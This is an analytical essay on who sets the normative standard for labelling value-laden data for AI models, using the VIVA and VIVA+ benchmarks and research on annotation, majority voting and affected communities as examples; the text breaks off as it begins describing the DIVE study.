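# Whose normative standards should guide the annotation of value-laden data for AI models

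## What value judgement does an annotator make, and how does it become a correct answer?

Data annotation means attaching labels, ratings or written answers to data so that developers can use them to train or test an AI model. Often the label records a plain fact, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but sometimes it also depends on what is right, appropriate or harmful. An item of the second kind is a value-laden scenario. To label it, an annotator needs a normative standard, which is the rule, body of opinion or authority that determines which answer counts as correct. The finished set of correct answers is the answer key, which computer scientists also call the ground truth. Many recent datasets of value-laden scenarios are made for multimodal models, which process images and text together. Developers hope to use these models in robots and assistive devices that act around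 people.

*VIVA* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) that presents a picture of an everyday situation and asks what to do about it. In one scenario, a visually impaired person is struggling to cross a road, and the answer key puts helping the person above ignoring the situation. Hu and colleagues cite this case in their ethics statement as an example of how their annotation prioritizes collective norms.

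### The judgements inside one label

An annotator who marks assistance as correct here has made three judgements: what the picture shows (a person, perhaps a white cane, a road, traffic), whether the person needs help, and what a bystander ought to do about it. A photograph rarely shows need directly, since need depends on what the person can do and wants. Two annotators can see the same scene and disagree about the need, or agree about the need and disagree about whether or how a stranger should step in.

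Small differences in wording matter here. One of the sentences that Hu and colleagues wrote as starting points for their image search describes a visually impaired person "attempting to cross at a traffic light", while the ethics statement describes the person as "struggling to cross the road". Every pedestrian waiting at a light is attempting to cross, but someone who writes "struggling" has already decided that the person needs help, and the only question left is whose job it is to give it.

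The answer options can also merge the two questions. In most of the items the paper reproduces, the option for doing nothing is some version of the statement that the person does not require any assistance and no action is necessary. This combines a claim about need with a decision about conduct. An annotator who thinks the person could use help, but that a stranger should wait to be asked, may find no option that matches their view.

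A collective norm is a rule of conduct that members of a community expect one another to follow. It is different from collectivism, a trait that psychologists attribute to whole cultures. Social psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, what people commonly do, from an injunctive norm, what people commonly approve of. On a busy street, for example, most passers-by may walk on, and most of them may still think that somebody should have stopped to help. An annotator who followed the descriptive norm would then choose "no action", while one who followed the injunctive norm would choose "assist".

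### From a search query to an answer key

VIVA's answers began to take shape before any annotator saw a picture. Hu and colleagues started from one-sentence descriptions of situations, some written by themselves and others by ChatGPT. They used these as search queries on Pinterest, Reddit and Google, removed duplicate, poor and offensive images, and kept 1,240. The first version of *VIVA* (2024), posted that July, had 1,062 images, which is why both numbers are in circulation. Most of the categories involve trouble, such as people in distress, dangerous or illegal behaviour, or children at risk. To catch models that raise false alarms, the team added a category of normal situations, such as people surfing or lounging on the grass, where the right thing is to leave them alone.

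For each picture, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, drafted a multiple-choice question. The prompt described the image as showing a situation of social concern, "such as individuals in need of assistance or engaging in inappropriate behaviors". It asked for one action in line with societal norms, plus others that seem reasonable but could turn out badly or depart from those norms. The prompt included two worked examples. In one, a woman in a parking garage notices a suspicious figure behind her, and the right answer is to offer to walk with her to her car or to a busier place. Another prompt told the model to make the options more complex. This is model-drafted annotation, in which a model writes the label first and a person accepts, edits or rejects it. It saves labour, but the draft may also steer the person who edits it.

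Six in-house annotators then selected and rewrote options until each picture had five actions, 6,200 in all. The annotators were proficient English speakers with backgrounds in computer science who lived in English-speaking areas. Between them they had lived experience of East Asia, Southeast Asia and North America. They completed training and a trial round, and earned $10 an hour on average. Hu and colleagues print the prompts they gave the model, but not any guidelines they may have given the annotators.

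Someone familiar with first aid or water rescue could object to some of the options. For a picture of a person in trouble in the water, the right answer is to throw a flotation device, and one of the wrong answers is to dive in at once. In a footnote, the team concedes that some of the wrong answers might be valid for, say, a professional rescuer, and explains that it focused on common responses without assuming such conditions. So the "bystander" in the answer key is an adult with no special training and no stated relation to anyone in the picture.

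A second annotator checked every item. When an item proved ambiguous, one of the authors modified the annotation to reach an agreement. This is called adjudication, which means settling a disputed label by discussion or by a further person's decision. Here that person belonged to the team that had chosen the situations and written the prompts, so the makers of the dataset took a direct part in labelling its hardest cases.

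Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Discipline and Label* that the people who request labels usually hold power over them. On their account, requesters put their own values into the task instructions, and a limited group within large technology companies and leading institutions often determines what counts as correct. Annotators seldom have a way to question the categories. VIVA fits this description only in part, because its annotators worked in-house and could rewrite the answers. That gave them more say than outsourced platform workers, the group Smart and colleagues mostly have in mind, tend to get. However, the most important instructions may well have been those given to the model.

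The team wrote down the values behind the action only after fixing the action itself. GPT-4 Turbo received the picture and the chosen action, then listed values that support the choice and "negative" values that are irrelevant to it or count against it. Annotators edited both lists, which left 8,610 values. One picture shows people struggling to lift a baby stroller up a flight of stairs, and the action marked correct is to approach and ask whether they need help. "Community support" is on the positive list and "promoting self-reliance" is on the negative one. The worked example given to the model for this step also includes the right to privacy among the values that do not support the action marked correct.

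Hu and colleagues add that a negative value remains a correct human value in itself. The annotators already had the action when they sorted the values by whether each one fit that action, so the procedure did not require anyone to weigh community support against self-reliance to choose an action. The last component, a written reason averaging 79 words, also started from the chosen action. The model drafted a justification, a person edited it, and another person verified the whole item.

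### The standard that VIVA claims

Hu and colleagues wanted the labels to capture a collective value, which they describe as how "the majority of people tackle a social situation" when they follow commonly agreed-upon values. This combines a descriptive norm, how most people act, with an injunctive one, the values they agree on. The two probably coincide when the question is whether to call an ambulance for an elderly person who has fallen, but at the road crossing the label could depend on which norm the annotator applies.

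The authors report no survey of what the public does or approves of, so both halves rest on estimates of the majority by six annotators, a language model and the authors. Those estimates may be good. For many of the items, such as the toddler standing on an open dishwasher door or the people on thin ice, it is hard to imagine a poll giving a different result. But a reader has no way to separate those items from the doubtful ones.

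The usual way to check whether annotators agree on a label is to measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often they give the same label, usually corrected for chance. The paper reports no such figure in the main text or the appendices. Its procedure could hardly have produced one, because the checker reviewed an annotation that someone else had already finished, and a proper figure would need several people to answer each question without seeing the key. The paper also has no human baseline, which would be the score of an outside group taking the same test. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an annotator objected to the road-crossing label before it became final.

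The paper warns that drafts from a language model may favour certain majority groups. In the worst case, the result is a majority-group default, a label that reflects the views of the largest or dominant group but is treated as everyone's. The paper also acknowledges that its annotation and task design prioritise collective norms and values, that they do not account for variation of values within groups, and that cultural differences may remain in the final annotations.

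This is hard to reconcile with their description of the values at stake as universal. Few people would object to their examples, such as helping others in distress, showing empathy and ensuring child safety, when they are stated so generally. But an answer key records that one specific action is better than four others for one picture, and people who share the general value can disagree about that.

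### What VIVA+ changed

A successor, *VIVA+* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), followed a year later with 1,317 images, taken from VIVA and five other datasets, and 6,373 multiple-choice questions. It had 20 annotators, up from six, who were paid $12 an hour. All were university students of computer science or related fields, proficient in English and based in English-speaking regions. By education, the team was about as uniform as the earlier one, though Hu and colleagues call it diverse. A model again wrote the first drafts, this time OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini, and the annotators reviewed and revised them.

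The checking was more elaborate than VIVA's. A second annotator independently reviewed every item for ambiguity, potential bias and unclear phrasing. Flagged items went to additional annotators, who had to resolve them by consensus, whereas VIVA had brought in an author. Three senior annotators then audited a random 30% of the dataset. As with VIVA, the paper and its appendices give no agreement figure, so it is unclear how often the annotators disagreed. They also omit how many items the reviewers flagged, how many answers changed as a result, and what the audit found.

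The new question types do more to expose the value judgement than the extra checking does. VIVA asked for the best action and so rolled perception, need and duty into one answer. VIVA+ has seven types of question, several of which pull these apart:

- Visual detail questions (1,185 of them) ask only what is in the picture.
- Critical information questions (1,203) ask which fact one would most need to know. For a driver who is drinking from a bottle, that may be whether the bottle contains alcohol.
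- Role questions (1,243) ask what is appropriate for a person in a given role. Jumping in after a drowning person may be expected of a professional rescuer and unsafe for an ordinary bystander.
- Constraint questions (986) ask for the best action with given tools, time and surroundings.

The role questions test a point about rescuers that VIVA makes in a footnote. The same scheme would let an annotator of the road crossing say that the critical missing fact is whether the person wants help, before anyone decides what a stranger should do. Questions about roles and constraints, which ask what to do, make up about 35% of the dataset.

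The remaining types concern inference and reflection. One covers why an expected action did not happen, especially where help might seem warranted. This leaves room for considering non-intervention, which VIVA rarely did, but it still treats help as the expected response and its absence as needing explanation.

The ethics statement also changed. In 2025, Hu and colleagues put "correct" in quotation marks and wrote that the answers reflect plausible interpretations or contextually appropriate actions given the information provided. They did not intend the answers as universal guidelines or as a prescription of specific moral conduct. This claim is more modest and more defensible than the 2024 one, but it is also vaguer. The 2024 paper named majority opinion as the standard, so someone could in principle check the labels against it, whereas the 2025 statement doesn't specify who judges an action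 "contextually appropriate".

### What the key does once it exists

People can use an answer key without reading the ethics statement. A script compares the model's letter with the letter in the key, and accuracy is the share of matches. VIVA's combined scores are stricter. A model that picks a different action gets zero for the item, and its values and reasons are evaluated only on items where its action matches the key. A model that leaves the pedestrian alone out of respect for the person's independence therefore gets the same zero as one that fails to notice the cane.

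The errors that Hu and colleagues discuss can have very different causes. GPT-4 Vision, an earlier OpenAI model, found no visible sign of distress in a woman in a stationary car and chose to do nothing, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a failure to see that she was injured. Qwen-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly identified that a person had slipped on a wet floor, but chose to complain to the building's management instead of offering to help the person up, on the grounds that the wet floor would cause more accidents. An accuracy score does not distinguish this difference in priorities from GPT-4 Vision's misreading of the scene.

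In one of the paper's experiments, adding the annotated values to the question raised GPT-4 Vision's accuracy in choosing actions from 84.1% to 91.1%, and other models improved too. The researchers conclude that relevant values play an essential role in such decisions. They may be right, but the annotated values came from a process that started with the action marked correct, so some of the gain may come from having a hint.

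GPT-4 Vision scored 84% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 had the best average on VIVA+ in 2025, at just under 85%. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the answer keys are still available for testing new models and for training.

The key has a more direct effect in training. The standard method, supervised fine-tuning, gives the model a question and adjusts its parameters to make the keyed answer more probable and the alternatives less probable. It does this by minimising −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the keyed answer. This loss is calculated in the same way whether every annotator would have given that answer or an adjudicator settled on it after an argument.

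Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 800 of the VIVA+ images with their questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the role questions rose from about 25%, close to chance with four options, to over 80%. Before training, the model tended to choose safe, generic actions whatever the role. Afterwards it chose the action that the key assigned to the paramedic or the social worker. Accuracy on the role questions also rose sharply when the test pictures came from categories of situation absent from the training data. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model already had some knowledge of social roles and that training brought it out. Whether or not that is right, a convention that a small team of students had written into the key now shaped the model's choices in kinds of situation it had not been trained on.

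A dataset can also do without a single right answer. *VisualActBench* (2025) gives each action a priority level that is meant to reflect human preference. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) contains 8,707 synthetic household images in which a robot could plausibly take several actions, each serving a different value. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching in tears, and the robot can mop the floor or comfort her. When a model makes its own choice, Han and colleagues mark nothing as wrong and record only which values it tends to prefer. (The ten models they tested leaned towards safety and accommodating people's routines, and away from privacy.) Their other task does have correct answers, because the prompt names a value and the model has to find the action that serves it. Those answers don't depend on what the robot ought to do, but they do depend on a judgement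 about which value each action serves, which language models made for this dataset.

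## Whose standard could an annotation project use?

VIVA's makers named majority opinion as their standard, but a year later they no longer said whose standard they used. To be clearer, a project could choose from roughly five options. It can apply a written rule from the developer or from the client who pays for the labels. It can follow the majority of its annotators or of some wider population. It can defer to the people the decision affects most, or look for principles that people with different values could all accept. These options could easily produce different labels for the visually impaired pedestrian at VIVA's road crossing.

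### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Whichever standard a project picks, it has to decide what to ask of its annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written rule and set aside their own views as far as they can. In descriptive annotation, they give their own judgement, and their differences are part of the data. "Descriptive" here means that the dataset describes what annotators believe. It has little to do with descriptive norms, since annotators may well have beliefs about how people ought to behave.

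In the road-crossing example, a project could ask annotators a descriptive question, such as "What do you think a passer-by should do?", or a prescriptive one, such as "Which action fits the attached guidelines?" The guidelines might state that passers-by should offer help aloud and touch the person only if that person agrees.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by randomly assigning 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group judged whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and judged whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group also judged posts against the criteria, but received only a short definition.

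| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here the observed agreement was 73.9%, but kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement. Chance agreement was this high because the annotators gave one of the two labels roughly four times in five.

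The control group, the most relevant one for datasets like VIVA, had a definition and a question that discouraged personal opinion. Yet its members agreed with each other no more than the people who were giving their own opinions. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with few instructions tend to fall back on their own views. Telling annotators to follow "societal norms" without further guidance may well have the same effect.

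High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently. It doesn't show that the guidelines define hate speech correctly, because twenty people told to mark every post as harmless would also agree perfectly.

Prescriptive annotation therefore suits a project that needs one specified behaviour, such as a platform that enforces a content policy or a manufacturer that has decided how its robot should act around pedestrians. When annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the project can correct both. Descriptive annotation suits a project that wants to know what people believe, or how many users would accept a given answer. It works poorly for producing a single answer key, because reducing the answers to one label discards the differences the project set out to collect. Descriptive annotation also makes carelessness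 hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

Röttger and colleagues want dataset makers to aim explicitly either to record a clear range of beliefs or to apply one belief consistently. Otherwise, they warn, a dataset does neither. A project can still do both in sequence, for example by surveying people first and using the results to write guidelines, but someone has to decide how the guidelines should handle disagreement among the people surveyed.

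### The developer's or client's rule

The best argument for a rule from the developer or client is accountability. The company that releases a model has to answer for the model's behavior, so it makes sense for that company to state in advance what it wants. Outsiders can then read the rule and object to it, which they can't do when the standard exists only in annotators' heads.

A client's rule can displace annotators' judgement almost completely. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and on 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. Annotators in Buenos Aires took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to quality control and finally to the client. When asked what quality meant, people at both companies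 said in various ways that it meant doing what the client expects.

For one project in Sofia, the client emailed instructions for annotators to sort every face in a set of photographs by sex, age band and ethnicity. The seven ethnic categories included "Caucasian", "Korean" and "Latino". The researchers asked how anyone could tell from a picture that a person was over 65. The question surprised the annotator who managed the project, who zoomed in on the area around someone's eyes and said everything was clear. Nobody on the team had come to him with a difficulty. The company's founder said that when in doubt, they would ask the client and usually obey.

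A prospective client let an annotation team in Buenos Aires invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. The freedom made the team uneasy. They were unsure whether a police car needed its own category, or whether an SUV was a car. The quality analyst explained that they tried to guess what the client would value most instead of looking at the footage and deciding what was useful. A reviewer recalled an earlier project where she had felt sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it, and then concluded that she had been wrong all along.

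The researchers chose these companies, which hired people from poor or vulnerable groups, partly because a clear hierarchy would make decisions easier to trace, so the study can't show how common such deference is across the industry. *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), a later summary on the Lamarr Institute's website, claims that differences in power shape datasets much more than annotators' own subjectivity does. The fieldwork supports the weaker claim that power matters a great deal, but it did not compare the two influences. Annotators generally found the labels obvious, and most did not experience them as an imposition. Several said that clear instructions made their work easier.

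For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada collected 210 instruction documents from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, and conducted 55 interviews, 43 of them with data workers. The documents contained threats to ban workers from a task and wording that prompted them to think about what the requester wanted. *Discipline and Label* gives a theoretical account of the same relationship, in which requesters hold power over workers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) grants that annotators have some power, since their labels determine which data count as right or wrong. But it compares them to the workers whom the political theorist Iris Marion Young called powerless, who take part in an activity without being able to change its terms.

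An obvious objection to the client's rule is that paying for labels gives a company authority over the work but not over moral questions, such as what a stranger owes to a blind pedestrian. A defender can reply that every other standard has the same problem, and that a written rule at least lets people see what they are objecting to. This is a good reply if the company publishes the rule. But in another of the Sofia projects, where annotators marked damage on cars, the client asked the researchers not to disclose the labels and commands because it considered them a strategic advantage.

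Rules also have gaps. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. A good answer should be accurate, refer the user to an expert and avoid causing needless anxiety. Three annotators who accept all of these principles but rank them differently will prefer different answers. Buyl and colleagues call this room for judgment "alignment discretion". In the two text datasets they examined, they judged the discretion excessive and found that annotators often used it arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues more generally that a principle does not determine how to apply it to a particular case. A rule such as "help people in need and respect their independence" would leave the same room for judgment at the crossing.

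Even a specific rule leaves room for judgement. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment where annotators judged outfits against a dress code. Annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the features the code prohibited. They seem to have thought about what would happen to the wearer.

Judges face the same problem, since laws also conflict and leave gaps. But as Buyl and colleagues point out, legal precedent develops case by case, which gives others time to review and correct it, whereas a model can repeat an annotator's unexplained choice across millions of conversations at once. One partial remedy, proposed in *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), is for annotators to record which guidelines they relied on for each item. A reviewer could then see that one annotator labelled the crossing under "help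 people in need" and another under "respect their independence", but the record would not settle which guideline should come first.

### The majority of annotators, or of everyone

Taking the majority label is simple and has a respectable history. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) reviews the main arguments for settling principles by vote. Groups may make better decisions than individuals. Giving each person one vote expresses equality. Majority rule also lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, which can make a decision legitimate and binding even on those who voted against it.

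Most of these arguments don't apply to annotators. Citizens live under the laws they vote for, but annotators may never meet the robot or the pedestrian, and nobody chose them as representatives. They are often a poor sample of the population too. Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, were younger and more likely to be white than the US population. Many projects also set no limit on how much one person may label, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset. Annotator majorities do have a practical advantage, because several people are usually better than one at catching slips. That is a reason to trust them on whether the pedestrian is holding a cane, but a much weaker reason to trust them on what a passer-by should do.

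Surveying a wider population would answer the complaint about representation. The best argument for doing so is that these people will have to live with the model's behavior, which gives their views a claim to be considered that the annotators' views lack. Such surveys are expensive, because representing opinion accurately takes dozens or hundreds of respondents for every item. Röttger and colleagues mention a project on toxic language that had 641 annotators but covered only 15 examples.

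Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built the text dataset *NormBank* by asking people about social expectations instead of morality. They gave experienced Mechanical Turk workers in the United States a setting and a behaviour, and the workers described circumstances in which that behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista on duty. The dataset contains about 155,000 norms for some 70,000 situations. Ziems and colleagues say that they wanted regularities in observable social life and that they imposed no ethical theory.

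This is easier to defend than VIVA's standard, but it also mixes descriptive and injunctive norms. The instructions define "expected" as required by duty or highly likely, and "unexpected" as forbidden, stigmatised or very unlikely.

Two *NormBank* annotators disagreed about whether Cambodians would be expected to honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year. One, who was probably familiar with the tradition, marked it as normal, and the other, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected. What Cambodians expect is a matter of fact, and most US annotators might get it wrong. Other evaluators later checked a sample of the annotations and, by majority vote, found only about half of them fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace such disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview. So even when the question is only what people expect, the majority of a particular pool of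 annotators may be the wrong group to ask.

### Why a count of opinions does not show what is right

A famous mathematical argument for trusting majorities goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If a question has a right answer, and each of 101 people independently has a 60% chance of finding it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Adding annotators therefore amplifies whatever tendency they already have, and counting their answers can't show whether that tendency is towards the truth.

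Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past widely accepted practices that we now regard as serious injustices, and we may be making similar errors. Even a perfectly representative poll of a past society could have endorsed those practices. He also points out that some preferences are about how other people live, and that counting these automatically could restrict those people's freedom.

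Counting votes can also fail to produce a winner when there are more than two options. Suppose three annotators rank three actions at the crossing. The first prefers offering help, then waiting, then alerting a traffic warden. The second prefers waiting, then the warden, then offering. The third prefers the warden, then offering, then waiting. Two of the three prefer offering to waiting, two prefer waiting to the warden, and two prefer the warden to offering, so every action loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can meet a short list of mild conditions in every case. Gabriel concludes from such results that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views, seems unable to settle whose views count and how to add them up.

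An invented example with two options shows the problem of whose views count. A hundred annotators are given the picture of the crossing. Groups A and B are sighted people from two cultural communities, and the remaining ten annotators are blind.

| Annotators | Offer help | Wait unless asked | Share for "offer help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (70) | 50 | 20 | 71.4% |
| Group B (20) | 8 | 12 | 40% |
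| Blind annotators (10) | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Everyone (100) | 61 | 39 | 61% |

The same answers can produce different labels, depending on how the project counts them. If every annotator has one vote, "offer help" wins with 61%. If each group has equal weight, the share for "offer help" is the average of 71.4%, 40% and 30%, or about 47%, and "wait" wins with about 53%. If the project counts only the answers of the blind annotators, whom the label affects most, "wait" wins with 70%.

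The project could also count everyone but give more weight to blind annotators. If each of them counts as *k* people, the totals are 58 + 3*k* for "offer help" and 32 + 7*k* for "wait", so "wait" wins if *k* is greater than 6.5. The result therefore depends on whether a blind person's view on this question is worth that of six sighted people or seven. The table provides no basis for deciding this, because the project has to choose *k* before it can calculate the result.

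Giving groups equal weight is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how someone defines the groups. Suppose the project splits group A by age into two halves of 35, each with 25 votes for "offer help" and 10 for "wait". The average share for "offer help" across what are now four groups rises to about 53%, so the label changes to "offer help" even though nobody changed their vote.

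Some weighting is purely statistical. If a project has decided to represent the adults of a particular country, and group A makes up a larger share of its annotators than of the census, there is a right way to correct for it. Choosing that population is a value judgement. One could argue for the country's adults because the model will operate there, or for the blind annotators because they know more about the situation and bear the consequences. The annotators could vote on which argument is better, but someone would first have to decide how to weight their votes.

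*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that transparent aggregation has the advantage of letting people understand how a collective decision weighs their values. The project in the example should publish its weights. The choice also has practical effects. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of text from 1,095 people and found that a model's behaviour changed with both the group of raters and the method for handling their disagreements.

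### The people most affected

Fleisig and colleagues give the two main reasons for listening most to the people affected: people differ in how much they know about a situation and in how much they stand to lose from a model's decisions. Averaging their labels ignores both differences. Fleisig and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "bias" that dataset makers often confuse, statistical deviation and prejudice. An annotator whose label is far from the average is statistically biased, but if that annotator belongs to the community in question and understands the item better than the others, the average label may be the prejudiced one.

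There is some evidence for both reasons, most of it from text. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 190 participants to rate 200 social media comments aimed at people with disabilities, and compared their ratings with those of AI models. The models rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, reports that volunteers with direct experience of a subject consistently outperform general crowdworkers on tasks about it. It recommends that community experts have a final veto over automatically produced labels.

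These findings are strongest where the label concerns harm to the person judging it. A disabled person's report that a comment is demeaning is itself good evidence that it is. The road crossing is a harder case. A blind pedestrian probably knows far more than a sighted annotator about whether the person in the picture needs help and what kind is useful. But the label also covers what a passer-by ought to do. Knowing more about the need doesn't automatically give the blind pedestrian the authority to decide that, since passers-by have a stake in it too, although usually a much smaller one.

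Affected people also disagree with one another. In the invented example, three of the ten blind annotators would want the offer. A veto for the group would presumably follow the other seven, so a majority would again overrule a minority, this time within the smaller group. People's expectations may also reflect how they have been treated. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with deprivation may become reconciled to it and ask for less than they deserve. Someone who has had enough bad experiences with strangers could prefer "wait" for that reason. But it would be presumptuous to assume this about any particular person, and sighted annotators have their own habits too.

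The more practical objection is that asking annotators about their backgrounds and experiences puts a burden on them. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study in which researchers invited annotators to talk about their own experiences of marginalisation before labelling posts that might be hateful. Several disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The researchers paid above the platform's minimum and limited the length of the questioning, but they still describe the emotional labour as a burden on the workers. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to explain how their background affected their judgements of fairness. The exercise led some to reconsider their views or recognise the limits of their knowledge, but it also left them emotionally exposed. It took 32 minutes on average, though it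 covered only two short rounds of labelling.

Supporters can reply that leaving affected people out also harms them later, when the model acts. Fleisig and colleagues consider the burden of taking part especially hard to justify when the group gets no matching benefit from the data. This suggests asking affected people only about items where their knowledge could change the label, so a project would not need to consult blind people about a picture of surfers, for example.

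### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values and will continue to. Even if someone had discovered the true moral theory, he argues, they could not reliably convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. So he replaces the search for the correct theory with the political question of how to choose principles for AI fairly, given this disagreement. He was writing about AI systems in general, not annotation, but labels used to train a model raise the same question on a small scale.

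He discusses three approaches, drawing heavily on the American political philosopher John Rawls:

- An overlapping consensus consists of principles that people endorse for different reasons. One person may support human rights because life is sacred, another because they reduce suffering.
- The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment where people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society, and so can't favour themselves.
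- Social choice and democratic procedures combine people's views or ask them to endorse principles after discussion.

Behind the veil, people would choose a rule for the crossing without knowing whether they will be the blind pedestrian, a passer-by who is late for work or one who is afraid of giving offence. This improves on a poll, since group A can no longer win simply by being large. But to choose sensibly, people would want to know how often an unrequested offer is welcome and how often it is a nuisance, and the thought experiment can't supply that information.

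This approach is appealing because it gives people who disagree with a label a reason to accept it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends a version called contractualist alignment, in which standards get their authority from fair and impartial agreement between people with different values. The idea also appears in technical work. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method for deriving a model's written principles from people's reasons and values. It evaluates the results partly by Rawls's requirement that a constitution be acceptable to everyone it governs.

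The most damaging objection is that agreement tends to disappear as principles become specific. Gabriel himself cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what the principles meant and how to apply them. He also notes that negative duties, such as not harming people, have wide support but give limited guidance, while positive duties to provide something are less widely supported but more informative. Helping a stranger is a positive duty. Both camps in the invented example would probably accept that nobody should seize the pedestrian's arm without permission, but that principle rules out only one label and doesn't settle whether to offer help or wait.

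Ruling out the actions nearly everyone would reject still improves an answer key, and a project could mark the remaining actions as contested. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that agreement may not be achievable, but expects people to agree on norms far more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Gabriel focuses largely on how people arrive at the principles. He wants a fair and inclusive process that produces detailed guidance with few gaps, and whose results remain acceptable once people have seen them in practice. A small annotation project could never meet all of these conditions, but it could borrow principles from a process that came closer.

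*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that agreement on a procedure addresses whose values a system should serve but leaves other sources of misalignment in place. Even when everyone accepts a label, a model can still learn the wrong lesson from it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report that builds on Gabriel's work, also favours principles that emerge from fair social deliberation, that people actively endorse, and that can vary with local customs. It adds that developers' early design choices and intentions matter. In annotation, those choices include the list of answers annotators can choose from. If "ask whether they would like help" is not on the list, it cannot become the correct answer through a vote or deliberation.

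## Do majority-group views become the default in labels and models?

A project that never chooses a normative standard still ends up with one, because somebody's answers become the labels. The concern is that those labels will reflect the majority group's views by default and that models will then learn them. Researchers have good evidence for parts of this account, but nearly all of it concerns judgements of harm and offence, and none of the studies below asked annotators what a bystander ought to do.

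### How one group's reading becomes the answer

Majority-group views can first become the default when annotators are recruited. VIVA's annotators, for instance, were a small and fairly uniform team, so people with other backgrounds could influence the labels only indirectly.

The design of the task, including its items and possible answers, can also distort labels. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui, Huang and Adel, 2025), a review of annotation for language models, calls this "instruction bias". One of its examples is sentiment labelling, where annotators usually have to choose between "positive", "negative" and "neutral". An annotator who reads a sentence as ironic or ambivalent, and who may come from a culture where people express feelings less directly, has no suitable option. The wording of the question matters too, since a model may give quite different answers to "Is this inappropriate?" and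 "Is this morally wrong?"

Annotators also have to interpret what they see, which is a particular problem with images and video. Cui and colleagues describe research on a gesture that signals patience in Egypt, positivity in Greece and confrontation in Italy. A team of Italian annotators could all label a picture of an Egyptian making this gesture "confrontational". Adding one Egyptian annotator would produce a disagreement, but the label would stay the same under majority voting.

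Annotators who don't know African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, often mark friendly phrases in it as hateful. A classifier trained on those labels will wrongly flag Black speakers' language as hateful more often than other speakers' language. This violates equalised odds, a fairness condition that requires a model's error rates to be the same for every group.

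Cui and colleagues also discuss a test in which researchers applied hate-speech classifiers trained on American data to translated data from languages such as Korean and Arabic. The classifiers' F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts they find with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, fell by up to 42%, and they missed four times as many hateful posts. Cui and colleagues attribute this to annotation bias in the American data. That may be part of the explanation, but they also mention that the targets of hatred differ between countries. If the training data contained no posts about the relevant groups, more diverse annotators would not have helped, because the fault lay in the choice of posts.

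### What DIVE measured

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), the largest relevant study with images, introduced a dataset called DIVE. The researchers, all at Google, studied whether people of different backgrounds see different harms in pictures that text-to-image models generate from written prompts.

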